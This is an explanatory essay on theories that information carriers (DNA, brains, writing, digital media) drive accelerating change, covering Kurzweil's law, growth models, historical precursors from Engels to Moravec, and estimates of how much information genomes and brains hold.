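# Information carriers, the evolution of evolvability and accelerating change

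## What does the theory claim?

An information carrier is a medium that stores information that organisms, people or machines can copy or pass on. The usual examples are DNA, brains, speech, print and digital memory. Several related theories hold that change on Earth has sped up over billions of years because each new carrier shortened the time until the next one. The best known is the "law of accelerating returns", which the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed in 1999.

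Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, give a typical version of the sequence. In theirs, RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, carried hereditary information until about 3.8 billion years ago, when DNA replaced it. The times after that are roughly these:

- from DNA to eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus): 1 billion years
- from eukaryotes to multicellular organisms with a nervous system: 2 billion years
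- from the first nervous systems to brains capable of language: 500 million years
- from language to writing: 100,000 years
- from writing to the printing press: 4,500 years
- to turn nearly all of humanity's recorded information into digital form: under 30 years

The intervals shrink enormously overall, but unevenly. The second is twice as long as the first. Most of the shrinking happens in one step, from 500 million years to 100,000, a factor of 5,000. The next step, to 4,500 years, is a factor of about 22. The last entry is the time people took to convert their records from under 1 percent digital in the mid-1980s to over 99 percent three decades later, whereas the other entries are waits for something new to appear. The comparable wait, from the printing press to the first programmable computers of the 1940s, was about 500 years, still much shorter than 4,500. Eukaryotes store their hereditary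 information in DNA, as bacteria do, so their arrival changed the organisation of the cell more than the storage medium. Gillings and colleagues call their values indicative and their list incomplete.

### Kurzweil's law

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the law as a series of propositions, starting with positive feedback. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Kurzweil includes technology in "evolution" and treats it as a continuation of biological evolution. For example, DNA gave life a digital record of what had worked. The body plans of the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago, then allowed organs such as the brain to develop quickly. Technology also builds on earlier stages, as when engineers use computers to design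 new computers.

Kurzweil adds that the "order" of the information increases as the process goes on. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a later restatement, defines order as "information that fits a purpose", which in biology is survival. By this definition, doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order, while a scientific theory that replaces two clumsy ones may have more order even if it contains less information. The definition is sensible, but it makes the proposition hard to test. One can say how well a chip serves the purpose of calculating cheaply, and perhaps how well a genome serves survival, but Kurzweil offers no common scale for comparing them, so there is no way to check that order has grown exponentially from genomes to chips.

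As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it. Total computing power therefore grows both because each chip does more and because factories make more chips. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, and he offers a set of equations that describe this.

The remaining proposition is that exponential growth continues after any one "paradigm" reaches its limits. Kurzweil uses the word for a particular method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then takes over and starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves add up to exponential growth. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then transistors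 already had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five such paradigms in computing since the 1890 US census, and therefore four handovers.

The law depends most on this part, and the support for it is mainly historical. Feedback explains why people have better tools for finding a successor, and Kurzweil points out that research money moves towards the next paradigm as the old one matures. Neither fact guarantees that a successor exists. Kurzweil considers the standard objection that exponential growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He answers that evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources, its own accumulated order and the variety of the surrounding world. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a case where that answer would fail. If the universe holds a finite number of useful facts,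 each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge as a whole follows an S-curve too.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts was double that of a decade before, and expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first year. A steady doubling every decade would give nearly 15,000 years; his figure is higher because he assumes that the acceleration also increases. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he stated the law more narrowly, for information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". The same book still presents the broad version as a story of six epochs, in which physics and chemistry lead to DNA, DNA to brains, and brains to technologies for storing information "from papyrus to hard drives". The two epochs still to come are a merger of human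 brains with computers and the spread of intelligence through the universe.

### What a carrier has to do

A sequence like this is evolutionary only if its members do more than hold data. Gillings and colleagues compare DNA with digital memory on five functions: storage, copying, variation among the copies, selection and expression. Selection means that some versions get copied more than others. Expression is the biologists' term for the effect that information has on the world. Cells read DNA and build a body, people act on what they hear or read, and computers run programs.

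The carriers perform these functions in different ways. Variation in DNA arises largely from copying errors and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, both of which are undirected. Digital copying is almost free of errors, so new versions come mostly from people who change a text or a program on purpose. Gillings and colleagues cite Wikipedia, which had received more than 750 million edits by the time they wrote, most of them deliberate. They call this kind of evolution Lamarckian, after the early nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on improvements acquired during life.

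An animal's brain stores and uses what the animal has learned, but it has no mechanism of its own for copying that information to another brain. The information is lost when the animal dies unless another animal learns it by watching or listening. A brain is therefore a full carrier only when combined with imitation, teaching or speech.

### Better results and better search

A medium that performs all five functions can support evolution without making it faster. Evolution can speed up through its own products only if the search for improvements gets better, that is, if evolvability increases. Biologists disagree about what evolvability means, and *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* lists several rival definitions. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart define it as an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation, useful or not. David Houle defines it as the variation that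 a population already contains. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg define it as the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. The theory of accelerating change needs something close to Wagner and Altenberg's definition: the capacity of a population or lineage to generate heritable variation that turns out to be useful.

Suppose two lineages of a four-legged animal run equally fast today. In one, each leg develops under separate genes, so a mutation that lengthens a leg leaves the animal lame. In the other, shared genes control the legs in pairs, so a single mutation lengthens both forelegs together. The second lineage is better at finding improvements because more of its random mutations are worth keeping. A longer leg is an improvement in results, whereas shared control of the legs improves the process that produces results and would keep helping in later rounds of selection.

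The biologist Richard Dawkins asked whether evolvability can itself evolve. He had in mind features that "open the floodgates to future evolution" (quoted in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*). *How evolution learns to generalise* describes a possible route. Past selection shapes how organisms develop, and development shapes which variants later selection can act on, so past evolution could steer later variation towards promising forms. Experiments are needed to determine whether natural selection favours such arrangements or only produces them by chance. Kurzweil's phrase "more capable methods" covers both improved results and improved search, and only improved search gives a reason to expect acceleration.

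### Three kinds of growth

A quantity accelerates if it gains more each year than the year before, even if its percentage growth falls, as happens when it grows as the square of time. Claims about accelerating change usually involve one of three stronger patterns. The philosopher Toby Ord gives equations for them in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which applies them to AI, but the mathematics is general. In the equations, W is the quantity, such as the stock of knowledge, dW/dt is its growth per unit of time, and a is a positive constant.

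- Exponential growth: dW/dt = aW. The quantity grows by a constant percentage, and its doubling time never changes.
- Double-exponential growth: dW/dt = aW log W. The percentage rate itself grows exponentially. Doubling times shrink, but the quantity stays finite at every date.
- Finite-time singularity: dW/dt = aW^p, with p greater than 1. The feedback is so strong that the equation reaches infinity at a definite date.

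The power p is the feedback exponent. The last equation gives exponential growth when p = 1, and when p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but faster than linear.

Take three quantities that all start at 2 and all reach 4 after ten years, with p = 2 for the singular one.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
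| 15 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 19 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 30 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 40 | 32 | 65,536 | – |

The doubling times explain the difference. In the exponential column, every doubling takes ten years. In the double-exponential column, the first takes ten years, the next 5.8, then 4.2, then 3.2. These times keep getting shorter, but slowly enough that their sum has no limit, so only finitely many doublings happen by any given date. In the singular column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (10 years, 5, 2.5 and so on). These times add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years.

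Kurzweil claims double-exponential growth. He calls the coming upheaval "the Singularity", meaning change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history, but he wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, and in 2024 that the word is a metaphor. Critics who dismiss him for predicting infinity are therefore attacking a claim he has denied. Models that do contain an infinity can still be useful, since a curve of that shape can describe a process well for a time before breaking down. Ord doubts that anyone in his field expects the infinity to arrive. The three patterns look alike early on. At year 15 their values in the table are 5.7, 7.1 and 8, and noisy historical data would make it hard to tell which pattern growth was following.

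### Five claims

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use and warned that writers often conflate them. He placed Kurzweil's law under two of them, accelerating change and self-improving technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), divided the idea of accelerating change into a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself. The strong claim, which someone can reject while accepting the core claim, is that the change follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when new technologies will arrive.

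The theory of information carriers divides further, into at least five claims that call for different evidence:

1. **Capacity and fidelity.** Later carriers hold more information and copy it with fewer mistakes.
2. **Better search.** Evolution, biological or cultural, gets better at producing variants worth keeping.
3. **Accumulation.** Skills and knowledge build up over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone.
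4. **Feedback.** The more knowledge there is, the faster new knowledge appears.
5. **Succession.** Each carrier helps to bring forth the next, and does so sooner than it arrived itself.

The claim about fidelity needs a qualification, because by Gillings and colleagues' own account, copying became less accurate in the step from DNA to speech. They give an error rate of about one in ten thousand to one million letters for RNA copying, and about one in a hundred million to ten billion for DNA copying. But they rate spoken transmission as low in fidelity, copying by scribes as medium and printing as high. Better copying therefore cannot explain any acceleration that speech brought.

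Any of the five claims can be true while another is false. Storage can grow without improvement in search, as in Kurzweil's example of the radiation recording. A culture that adds ten useful techniques every generation accumulates knowledge, but at a constant rate, with no feedback. Feedback could be strong within a single medium, as when printed science speeds up further science in print, and never lead to a new carrier.

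Succession is the easiest of the five to accept too quickly, because it combines a claim about dependence with a claim about timing. Gillings and colleagues say that each transition depended on the activity of the replicators before it, which is hard to dispute because no one could have invented writing without language. But one transition can be necessary for the next without making it come sooner. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen, whose argument Sandberg summarises, offers a mechanism for the acceleration. When people leave their solutions in a shared medium, others can find and build on them, so a better medium speeds up innovation, and some of the innovations improve the medium. This loop could plausibly have operated from writing to print to computers. It is much less clear what would have had the same effect between the first DNA and the first nervous system. That period lasted some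 three billion years, and the second interval within it was longer than the first.

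## Who proposed it before Kurzweil?

The idea that progress speeds up further progress is at least 150 years older than Kurzweil's law. The quantity people measured changed most in that time. Early writers counted coal and horsepower, and no one counted bits until the second half of the twentieth century.

Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, stated the core of the idea in 1844. He was arguing against the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Engels accepted that population grows in proportion to the size of the last generation. But he wrote that science grows geometrically too, because it "advances in proportion to the knowledge bequeathed to it by the previous generation" (quoted in Red Sails' *Engels and Science*). In modern terms, this is exponential growth, with a feedback exponent of 1.

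Engels therefore proposed a cause, the inheritance of knowledge, but had hardly any evidence. He pointed to the chemists Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig, whose work had improved farming. Their success shows that science can raise harvests, but not that scientific knowledge grows in proportion to how much already exists. If each discovery made the next one harder to find, knowledge could build on itself and still grow more slowly than Engels thought.

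### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

The American historian Henry Adams wrote in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his memoir, that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 (recounted in Allen 1952, *Faster, Faster*). By his estimate, tonnage grew more slowly, because a ton of coal did three or four times as much work in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings multiply power by 64, so tonnage needed to grow only 16 to 21 times, which means doubling every 14 or 15 years.

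Adams offered ocean steamers as a second measure. In 1905 a passenger could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving this every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. This is a weak check, since he assumed the rate and then found the result plausible. Both series also describe plain exponential growth, at about 7 percent a year.

Adams looked to physics for a cause. Higginson and Smith (2001), in *Consuming energies*, argue that he and his brother Brooks drew on the energy physics of Lord Kelvin to explain America's economic power. In *A Dynamic Theory of History*, another chapter of the memoir, Adams defines progress as "the development and economy of Forces", where a force is anything that does work or helps to do it. He argues that the forces of nature attract people, as one mass attracts another, whereas the usual account of invention has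 people capturing the forces. He compares the speed-up after 1500 to the acceleration of a falling body. Information carriers have only a small part in this history. Adams lists writing, along with metals and instruments, as a way of economising on force, and he includes the printing press, with the compass and gunpowder, among the things that pulled Europe forward.

Adams went on to calculate when the acceleration would end in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it posthumously in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The essay's title refers to the phase rule of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which concerns the conditions under which a substance can exist as a solid, a liquid or a gas. Adams treats human thought as a substance that passes through phases, with a sudden change at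 each critical point.

He first tried gravity as the law of motion, and compared society with the comet that swung around the sun in 1843. The comet turned out to accelerate too slowly. Society's power had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, which is a thousandfold increase. Adams therefore switched to what he called the electric law of squares, by which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. Applied to time, the rule makes each phase last the square root of the previous one, counted in years:

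- **Religious phase:** 300 squared, or 90,000 years, ending in 1600
- **Mechanical phase:** 300 years, from 1600 to 1900
- **Electric phase:** the square root of 300, which Adams rounded to 17.5 years, ending in 1917
- **Ethereal phase:** the square root of 17.5, or about four years, ending in 1921

By this calculation, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams added that it would make little difference if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years. The two later phases would then last 20 years and about 4.5 years, and the limit would fall around 2025.

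He left open what would happen there. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly. Because his forecast allowed for both stagnation and transformation, little in it could be proved wrong except its two dates, which have now passed.

The arithmetic was unsound because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, which means 17 years only because Adams counted in years. Three hundred years are also 3 centuries or 3,600 months, and the same rule then gives about 173 years or 5 years.

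| Unit | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |

Adams's rule can't be a law of nature, because its results depend on the choice of calendar unit. It also doesn't produce a finite-time singularity. After the four-year phase come phases of two years, 17 months and 14 months, and they continue forever, each a little closer to one year. Adams stopped at 1921 because he could imagine no phase of thought beyond the ethereal one.

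The choice of starting point is also a problem. Adams suggested that a physicist might date the end of the mechanical phase to around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. With that date, his rule puts the limit of thought in 1890, almost two decades before he wrote the essay.

Adams's physics has aged no better. The ether of his last phase was the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, and Einstein had already shown in 1905 that physics could do without it. Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, describes Adams as a Newtonian who tried to apply mechanical laws to society, and judges the result a failure as science, though the dynamo partly succeeded as a metaphor. He compares Adams with the inventor Nikola Tesla, who in 1900 treated humanity as a moving mass whose energy equals half the mass times the square of its velocity. Tesla concluded that food, peace and work could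 raise this energy without practical limit, while Adams expected society to run down. Since they reached opposite forecasts from much the same physics, the physics probably did little to determine either one.

### From energy to inventions

The American sociologist William Ogburn looked for a cause within culture. In a 1922 book on social change, he argued that the number of new inventions depends on how many things already exist to invent with. Nobody could have built a streetcar from the materials and techniques of the last ice age. Once people had steam power and a stock of wheels, pistons and pulleys, many inventions became possible at the same time.

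This adds a mechanism to Engels's argument: inventions are largely combinations of earlier ones. Ogburn compared the process to compound interest, in which interest itself earns interest. He noted that the comparison is imperfect, because societies sometimes lose techniques and some inventions lead to more than others. The steam engine, for example, led to far more than the steam turbine did. He also expected growth to come in jumps, with a burst of activity after each fundamental invention, rather than at a constant rate.

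Ogburn's evidence included the pace of change in stone tools. By the chronology he used, the two earliest changes took about 25,000 years each, and later ones took 10,000 and 5,000. Archaeologists have since extended the early periods to hundreds of thousands of years, which strengthens the contrast. Ogburn also listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. These coincidences suggest that the timing of a discovery depends a good deal on the state of knowledge, but they don't show how fast discoveries multiply as knowledge grows.

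Ogburn wanted a yearly count of inventions, but he saw that any such list would exaggerate the acceleration because records are fuller for recent times. American patents since the 1840s gave him a partial substitute. His argument against a biological cause was stronger. Skeletons show little or no change in the human body or brain size since the last ice age, so the later speed-up must have come from something else. Culture was the obvious candidate, though Ogburn acknowledged that population had also grown, and more people can make more inventions even if each person is no more productive.

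Hornell Hart, another American sociologist, collected longer series. Between the 1930s and the 1950s he plotted measures such as speed records, the range of weapons and life expectancy. A single technique usually followed an S-curve, but another with a steeper curve often replaced it, so the whole series accelerated. Kurzweil's succession of paradigms has the same form. Hart mainly contributed curves, and he chose subjects in which progress was conspicuous. Others, such as reading speed, would have shown very little acceleration.

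In 1945 the mathematician and demographer Alfred Lotka connected these trends to evolution. Most species adapt through slow changes in their bodies, but Lotka observed that humans adapt much faster by making artificial aids to their senses and limbs, such as microscopes and vehicles. He called this "exosomatic evolution", meaning evolution outside the body. The idea explains why the pace could jump when toolmaking began, since a better tool can spread within one generation, but it does not by itself explain why the pace should keep rising afterwards. Lotka also still thought in terms of energy, and his paper's larger thesis was that natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through the living world.

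The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a conversation between two mathematicians, Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, who was also one of the founders of computing. In a 1958 memorial article for von Neumann, Ulam recalled that they had talked about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This one-sentence recollection contains no data, equation or date, and no explanation of what causes the acceleration. Von Neumann left no testable theory of accelerating change, though people often cite the recollection as the origin of the modern idea.

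### Sagan counts the bits

By then scientists had a way to compare genes with books. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory that measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Biologists then worked out the structure of DNA and, in the 1960s, the genetic code. Genes, brains and libraries all store information, though they have little in common as machines and horsepower is a poor measure of any of them.

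The astronomer Carl Sagan used this common unit, the bit, in *The Dragons of Eden*, his 1977 book on the evolution of intelligence. He began with DNA, in which each position holds one of four chemical letters. Picking one out of four takes two yes-or-no questions, or two bits. Sagan put human DNA at about 20 billion bits, then converted that number into printed books to make it easier to picture. Six bits can specify one of 64 characters. With six letters to a word, 300 words to a page and 500 pages to a book, the information in human DNA would fill some 4,000 volumes.

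Sagan estimated the brain's capacity from its wiring. He assumed 10 billion nerve cells, each with about 1,000 synapses (the junctions through which cells signal to one another), and counted one bit per synapse. The total is 10 trillion bits, which is 500 times his figure for the DNA and would fill nearly 2 million printed volumes. He noted that it would be ten times larger with 10,000 synapses per cell. Later counts have revised both estimates, lowering the one for DNA to about 6 billion bits in a single set of human chromosomes.

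Sagan then plotted the two quantities against the history of life. For a long time, all the information was genetic. Brains at first held far less information than genes, but the amount they held grew faster. The lines cross in the Carboniferous period, roughly 360 to 300 million years ago. According to Sagan, an early reptile then became the first animal with more information in its brain than in its genes. He regarded much of the history of life since then as the gradual and incomplete dominance of brains over genes.

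The date of that crossing is much less certain than the general trend. Fossils of that age preserve neither DNA nor synapses, so estimates for extinct reptiles have to come from living animals. The result also depends heavily on genome size, which has little to do with how complex an animal is. Some salamanders have ten times as much DNA as a human. The honeybee has a small brain but has also crossed the line, because its genome is small too. It has about a million nerve cells and a genome of some 250 million letters, which by Sagan's rules come to about a billion bits in the brain and half a billion in the genes.

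A deeper problem with comparing synapses to DNA letters is that they do different jobs, since a brain, unlike DNA, cannot copy its contents by itself. Both of Sagan's figures also measure storage capacity rather than how much of it is used. Twenty billion bits of DNA may include long stretches that make no difference to the organism, and nobody knows how many of the brain's synapses hold distinct information.

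Sagan explains the growing importance of brains by how quickly genes and brains can change, so his explanation does not depend on the exact totals. He estimates that one advanced species takes perhaps 100,000 years to emerge from another, while an animal that learns can change its behaviour within its lifetime. When conditions change quickly, an animal that relies on instructions fixed in its genes is at a disadvantage. For humans, the drawback of relying on learning is a long and helpless childhood, in which they have to learn what other species inherit.

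Sagan's third store was information kept outside the body, which he called "extrasomatic", with writing as the main example. Lotka had used a similar term, but mostly for equipment that extends what a body can do, whereas Sagan meant knowledge. Humans have had this store for only the last few tenths of a percent of their existence. A library can hold more information than one brain, and its contents survive the reader's death.

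Genes, brains and writing are successive carriers of information, and each can change faster than the last. This is a good reason to expect the pace of change to rise whenever a new carrier takes over. Sagan gave much less reason to think that each carrier made the next arrive sooner. He also did not claim that genetic evolution itself had become better at producing improvements, a possibility Dawkins later raised.

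The same book contains the "cosmic calendar", probably the most famous picture of accelerating change. Sagan scaled the history of the universe, which he took to be 15 billion years, down to a single year, so that one second stands for 475 years. Life begins in late September, agriculture appears about 40 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and all of recorded history fits into the last ten seconds. The calendar shows well how recent human history is, but as evidence of acceleration it has the defect that Ogburn had noticed in lists of inventions. People know more about recent events and care more about them, so they mark more of them. An author who chose only events in the history of stars would have few to mark in December.

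### Moravec and the next carrier

Sagan expected the next step in intelligence to be a partnership between people and intelligent machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, went further in *Mind Children* (1988), where he argued that machines would take over from biology altogether. He drew an analogy with a theory about the origin of life by the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, in which the first replicators were clay crystals that came to use carbon compounds. The carbon compounds eventually became able to copy themselves without the clay, and displaced it. Moravec thought that human genes had built brains, and brains had built a culture, in much the same way, and that this culture was about to produce machines that could maintain and improve themselves without human bodies.

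The analogy offers a mechanism for succession, in which a carrier develops a helper that then replaces it. But its first case is a hypothesis, because no one has found evidence that life began in clay. The analogy also doesn't address when these replacements happen.

Moravec based his dates on a graph of how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy, from mechanical calculators around 1900 to the electronic computers of the 1980s. The amount had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled about every two. To estimate how much computing a brain does, he compared the human retina with robot vision programs that performed similar tasks, then scaled the answer up to the whole brain and arrived at about 10 trillion calculations per second. Extending his curve, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030.

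The hardware forecast for supercomputers proved too cautious. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion calculations per second in 2002, but it was built to model the climate, and nobody had a program that would have made it think. Moravec's graph measured only speed. It was also a plain exponential, and he didn't publish equations in which better computers speed up the design of their successors until 1999.

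## How much information can genomes, brains, libraries and computers hold?

Sagan compared genes and brains by counting the bits they hold. The same method works for books, hard disks and artificial neural networks, and we can use it to test the first of the theory's five claims, that later carriers hold more information and copy it with fewer mistakes. Because the totals are large, people usually give them in bytes, which are eight bits each. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and the terabyte, petabyte, exabyte and zettabyte are each a thousand times the unit before.

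A byte count can mean several things. Storage capacity is the most a medium can hold. Unique content is what remains after removing copies and empty space. Functional information is the part that affects what its bearer can do. A one-terabyte disk filled with copies of a single cookbook has a terabyte of capacity but only one cookbook of unique content. Its functional information is smaller still, because many other wordings of the recipes would produce the same meals.

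### Genomes

A single set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion DNA letters. Each letter can hold two bits, so the set can hold about 0.8 gigabytes. Most cells carry two sets, one from each parent, but the second repeats nearly all of the first.

Some organisms have far more DNA than humans do. The largest animal genome that Gillings and colleagues list, that of a lungfish, has 129 billion letters, over 40 times as many as ours. Among flowering plants, genome sizes differ by a factor of a thousand, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. Much of this DNA seems to make no difference to the organism.

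Biologists can estimate how much of a genome matters by comparing species. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, so functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* applies this idea to insertions and deletions of letters. Stretches of DNA gain and lose functions over time, so distantly related species share less functional DNA than close relatives do. The study corrects for this by measuring the shared amount at several evolutionary distances and extrapolating to zero distance. It finds that 253 million letters of the human genome are under selection, with a range of 220 to 286 million. At two bits per letter, that is about 63 megabytes.

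Other evolutionary studies estimate that between 3 and 15 percent of the genome is functional. The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity along the genome, put the figure at 80 percent. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells transcribed it or certain proteins attached to it. *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover* argues that such activity may have no consequence for the organism, and counts as functional only what affects fitness. The theory of accelerating change needs this stricter definition, because DNA without a function does nothing for its bearer, even if it may acquire a function later.

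Even 63 megabytes probably overstates the functional information, because useful DNA can often tolerate some changes. In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed measuring functional information by the share of all possible sequences that do a given job. If one in a thousand works, the functional information is about 10 bits, since it takes about 10 yes-or-no questions to narrow a thousand possibilities to one. He and Anthony Keefe had earlier searched random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. About one in 100 billion did. Binding ATP as well as those proteins did therefore takes about 37 bits of functional information, while specifying the exact sequence of one such protein takes 346. Nobody has measured functional information this way for a whole genome.

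### Copying errors and genome length

Copying accuracy limits how long a genome can be. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971, and biologists call it the error threshold. Suppose that copying gets each letter wrong with probability u and that the genome has L letters. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Now suppose that the best version of the genome reproduces s times as fast as its mutants. It can maintain itself only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means that

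L < (ln s) / u.

Above that length, copying produces mutants faster than selection removes them, and the population loses the best version even though nothing outcompetes it. The advantage s has little effect on the limit because its logarithm changes slowly. A twofold advantage gives ln s = 0.7, and a tenfold advantage gives 2.3. The limit is therefore roughly 1/u, so a genome can be about as long as the number of letters copied per mistake.

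The error rates that Gillings and colleagues collected fit this fairly well. They imply a limit of between 10,000 and a million letters for RNA, and the genomes of RNA viruses have between 1,700 and 30,000. Coronaviruses have the longest, and unlike most RNA viruses, they carry an enzyme that corrects copying mistakes. For DNA, the implied limit is between 100 million and 10 billion letters. Some plants and animals have longer genomes, which is possible because only letters where a change does harm count towards the limit.

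Eigen's formula also creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Without enzymes, copying might get one letter in a hundred wrong, which would limit a genome to about a hundred letters. That is too short to encode an enzyme that would copy more accurately. Biologists have not agreed on how life got past this obstacle. Once it had, better copying allowed longer genomes, which could encode better copying machinery.

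This is a case of a carrier's products improving the carrier, but it did not lead to endless growth. Many bacteria make only about one mistake per ten billion letters copied, so they could maintain genomes of billions of letters. Yet after more than three billion years of evolution, the average bacterial genome has about 3 million letters.

Errors hardly limit digital media any more. Shannon proved in 1948 that adding enough redundancy can make errors as rare as desired, even over a noisy channel. Gillings and colleagues give error rates for digital copying from one in a million bits down to one in 10^17. At the lowest rate, copying a one-gigabyte file 12 million times would produce, on average, about one wrong bit.

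### Brains

Estimates for the human brain differ far more than those for the genome. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) lists several. Von Neumann's early estimate of 10^20 bits counted all the nerve impulses of a lifetime. Estimates based on the number of synapses run from about 10^13 to 10^15 bits. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured what people remember instead of relying on anatomy.

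Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. He often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove the effect of lucky or intelligent guesses. He then converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

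Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that Landauer's estimate drew a detailed published critique, to which he replied. Their own estimate is similarly modest, at 12.5 million bits for what an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. Nearly all of this is word meanings. They assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words whose meanings vary along 300 dimensions, with one bit per dimension. Syntax adds only about 700 bits. Their bounds for the total run from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, so even the upper bound is only about 5 megabytes.

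In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Across 17 pairs, the two sizes typically differed by about 8 percent, while sizes in the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. At that precision, the range allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

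A later analysis, led by Mohammad Samavat, used information theory to sort the synapses into 24 strength categories. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) reports a result of 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. The agreement with the earlier study is reassuring, although the two studies shared several researchers and both used the rat hippocampus.

News coverage of the 2015 result scaled it up to a petabyte for the human brain. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives that figure and a count of 100 trillion synapses, but at 4.7 bits each, that many synapses would hold only 59 terabytes, about one-seventeenth of a petabyte. The smaller figure is still 47 times Sagan's estimate and more than 100,000 times Landauer's.

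Most of the gap between Landauer's figure and the synapse count arises because the synapse count measures capacity, while Landauer estimated how much people put into it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) shows how slowly that happens. Most of the measurements of human performance it collects are near 10 bits per second. A fast typist enters ten characters a second, and English carries only about one bit per character because it is so predictable. A champion at memorising the order of a shuffled deck took 12.74 seconds to memorise 226 bits, about 18 bits per second. Reading and speech reach 30 to 45 bits per second, so 10 is a rough average at best.

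Someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome, generously assuming that every letter of it shapes the brain. The total, about 5 gigabytes, is less than a ten-thousandth of the synapses' capacity.

Zheng and Meister's rate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. In typing, pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. People may therefore absorb information that these measurements miss, and Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. In reply, Zheng and Meister point to kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to the stripes. They calculate that a kitten needed to learn only about two bits to adapt. The example covers one feature of one sense,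 so it doesn't rule out a good deal of unconscious learning elsewhere. But to fill 59 terabytes, a person would have to store about 150,000 bits every second for a century, and nobody has found evidence of learning at anywhere near that rate.

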